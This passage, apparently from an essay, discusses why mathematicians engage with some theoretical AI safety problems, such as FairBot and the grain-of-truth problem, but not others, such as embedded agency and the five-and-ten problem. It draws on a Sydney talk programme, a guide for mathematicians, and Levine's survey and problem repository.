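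Mathematicians may also not know where to begin. The organizers of the University of Sydney's *Mathematical Science of AI Safety*, a programme of talks in late 2025, wrote that many mathematicians want to help but "lack a clear entry point". Their first session after the introduction was Cole Wyeth's lecture on Solomonoff induction, the theory of prediction behind AIXI. In a guide for mathematicians, alkjash warns that AI safety is not a single problem like the Riemann hypothesis. Levine's survey doesn't settle the matter either, because he organized it by mathematical field. That favours questions that already belong to a field, and embedded agency doesn't yet belong to one.

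These are good reasons not to treat outsiders' silence as rejection, but they don't explain why outsiders took up some of the field's questions and not others. Researchers from the same group, with the same academic standing, wrote about both FairBot and the five-and-ten problem. Logicians and game theorists could work on FairBot without first agreeing on what an agent would have achieved by choosing differently. It also helped that game theorists were already interested in such programs, as economists were in the grain-of-truth problem, so we can't credit exactness alone.

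Some people have looked at these problems and lost interest because of the kind of work involved, which more publicity wouldn't change. One participant in an online discussion liked questions such as whether an algorithm with a given running time exists, but had little taste for turning real-world problems into mathematical ones. This person found that AI safety mostly needed the second kind of work, and that the mathematics in corrigibility felt like an afterthought.

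Levine's repository accepts submissions of new problems, and an associated collection of Lean proofs records verdicts on proposed solutions. Someone could submit the five-and-ten problem, but they would first have to specify what counts as a correct answer about what would happen if the agent took the other bill.
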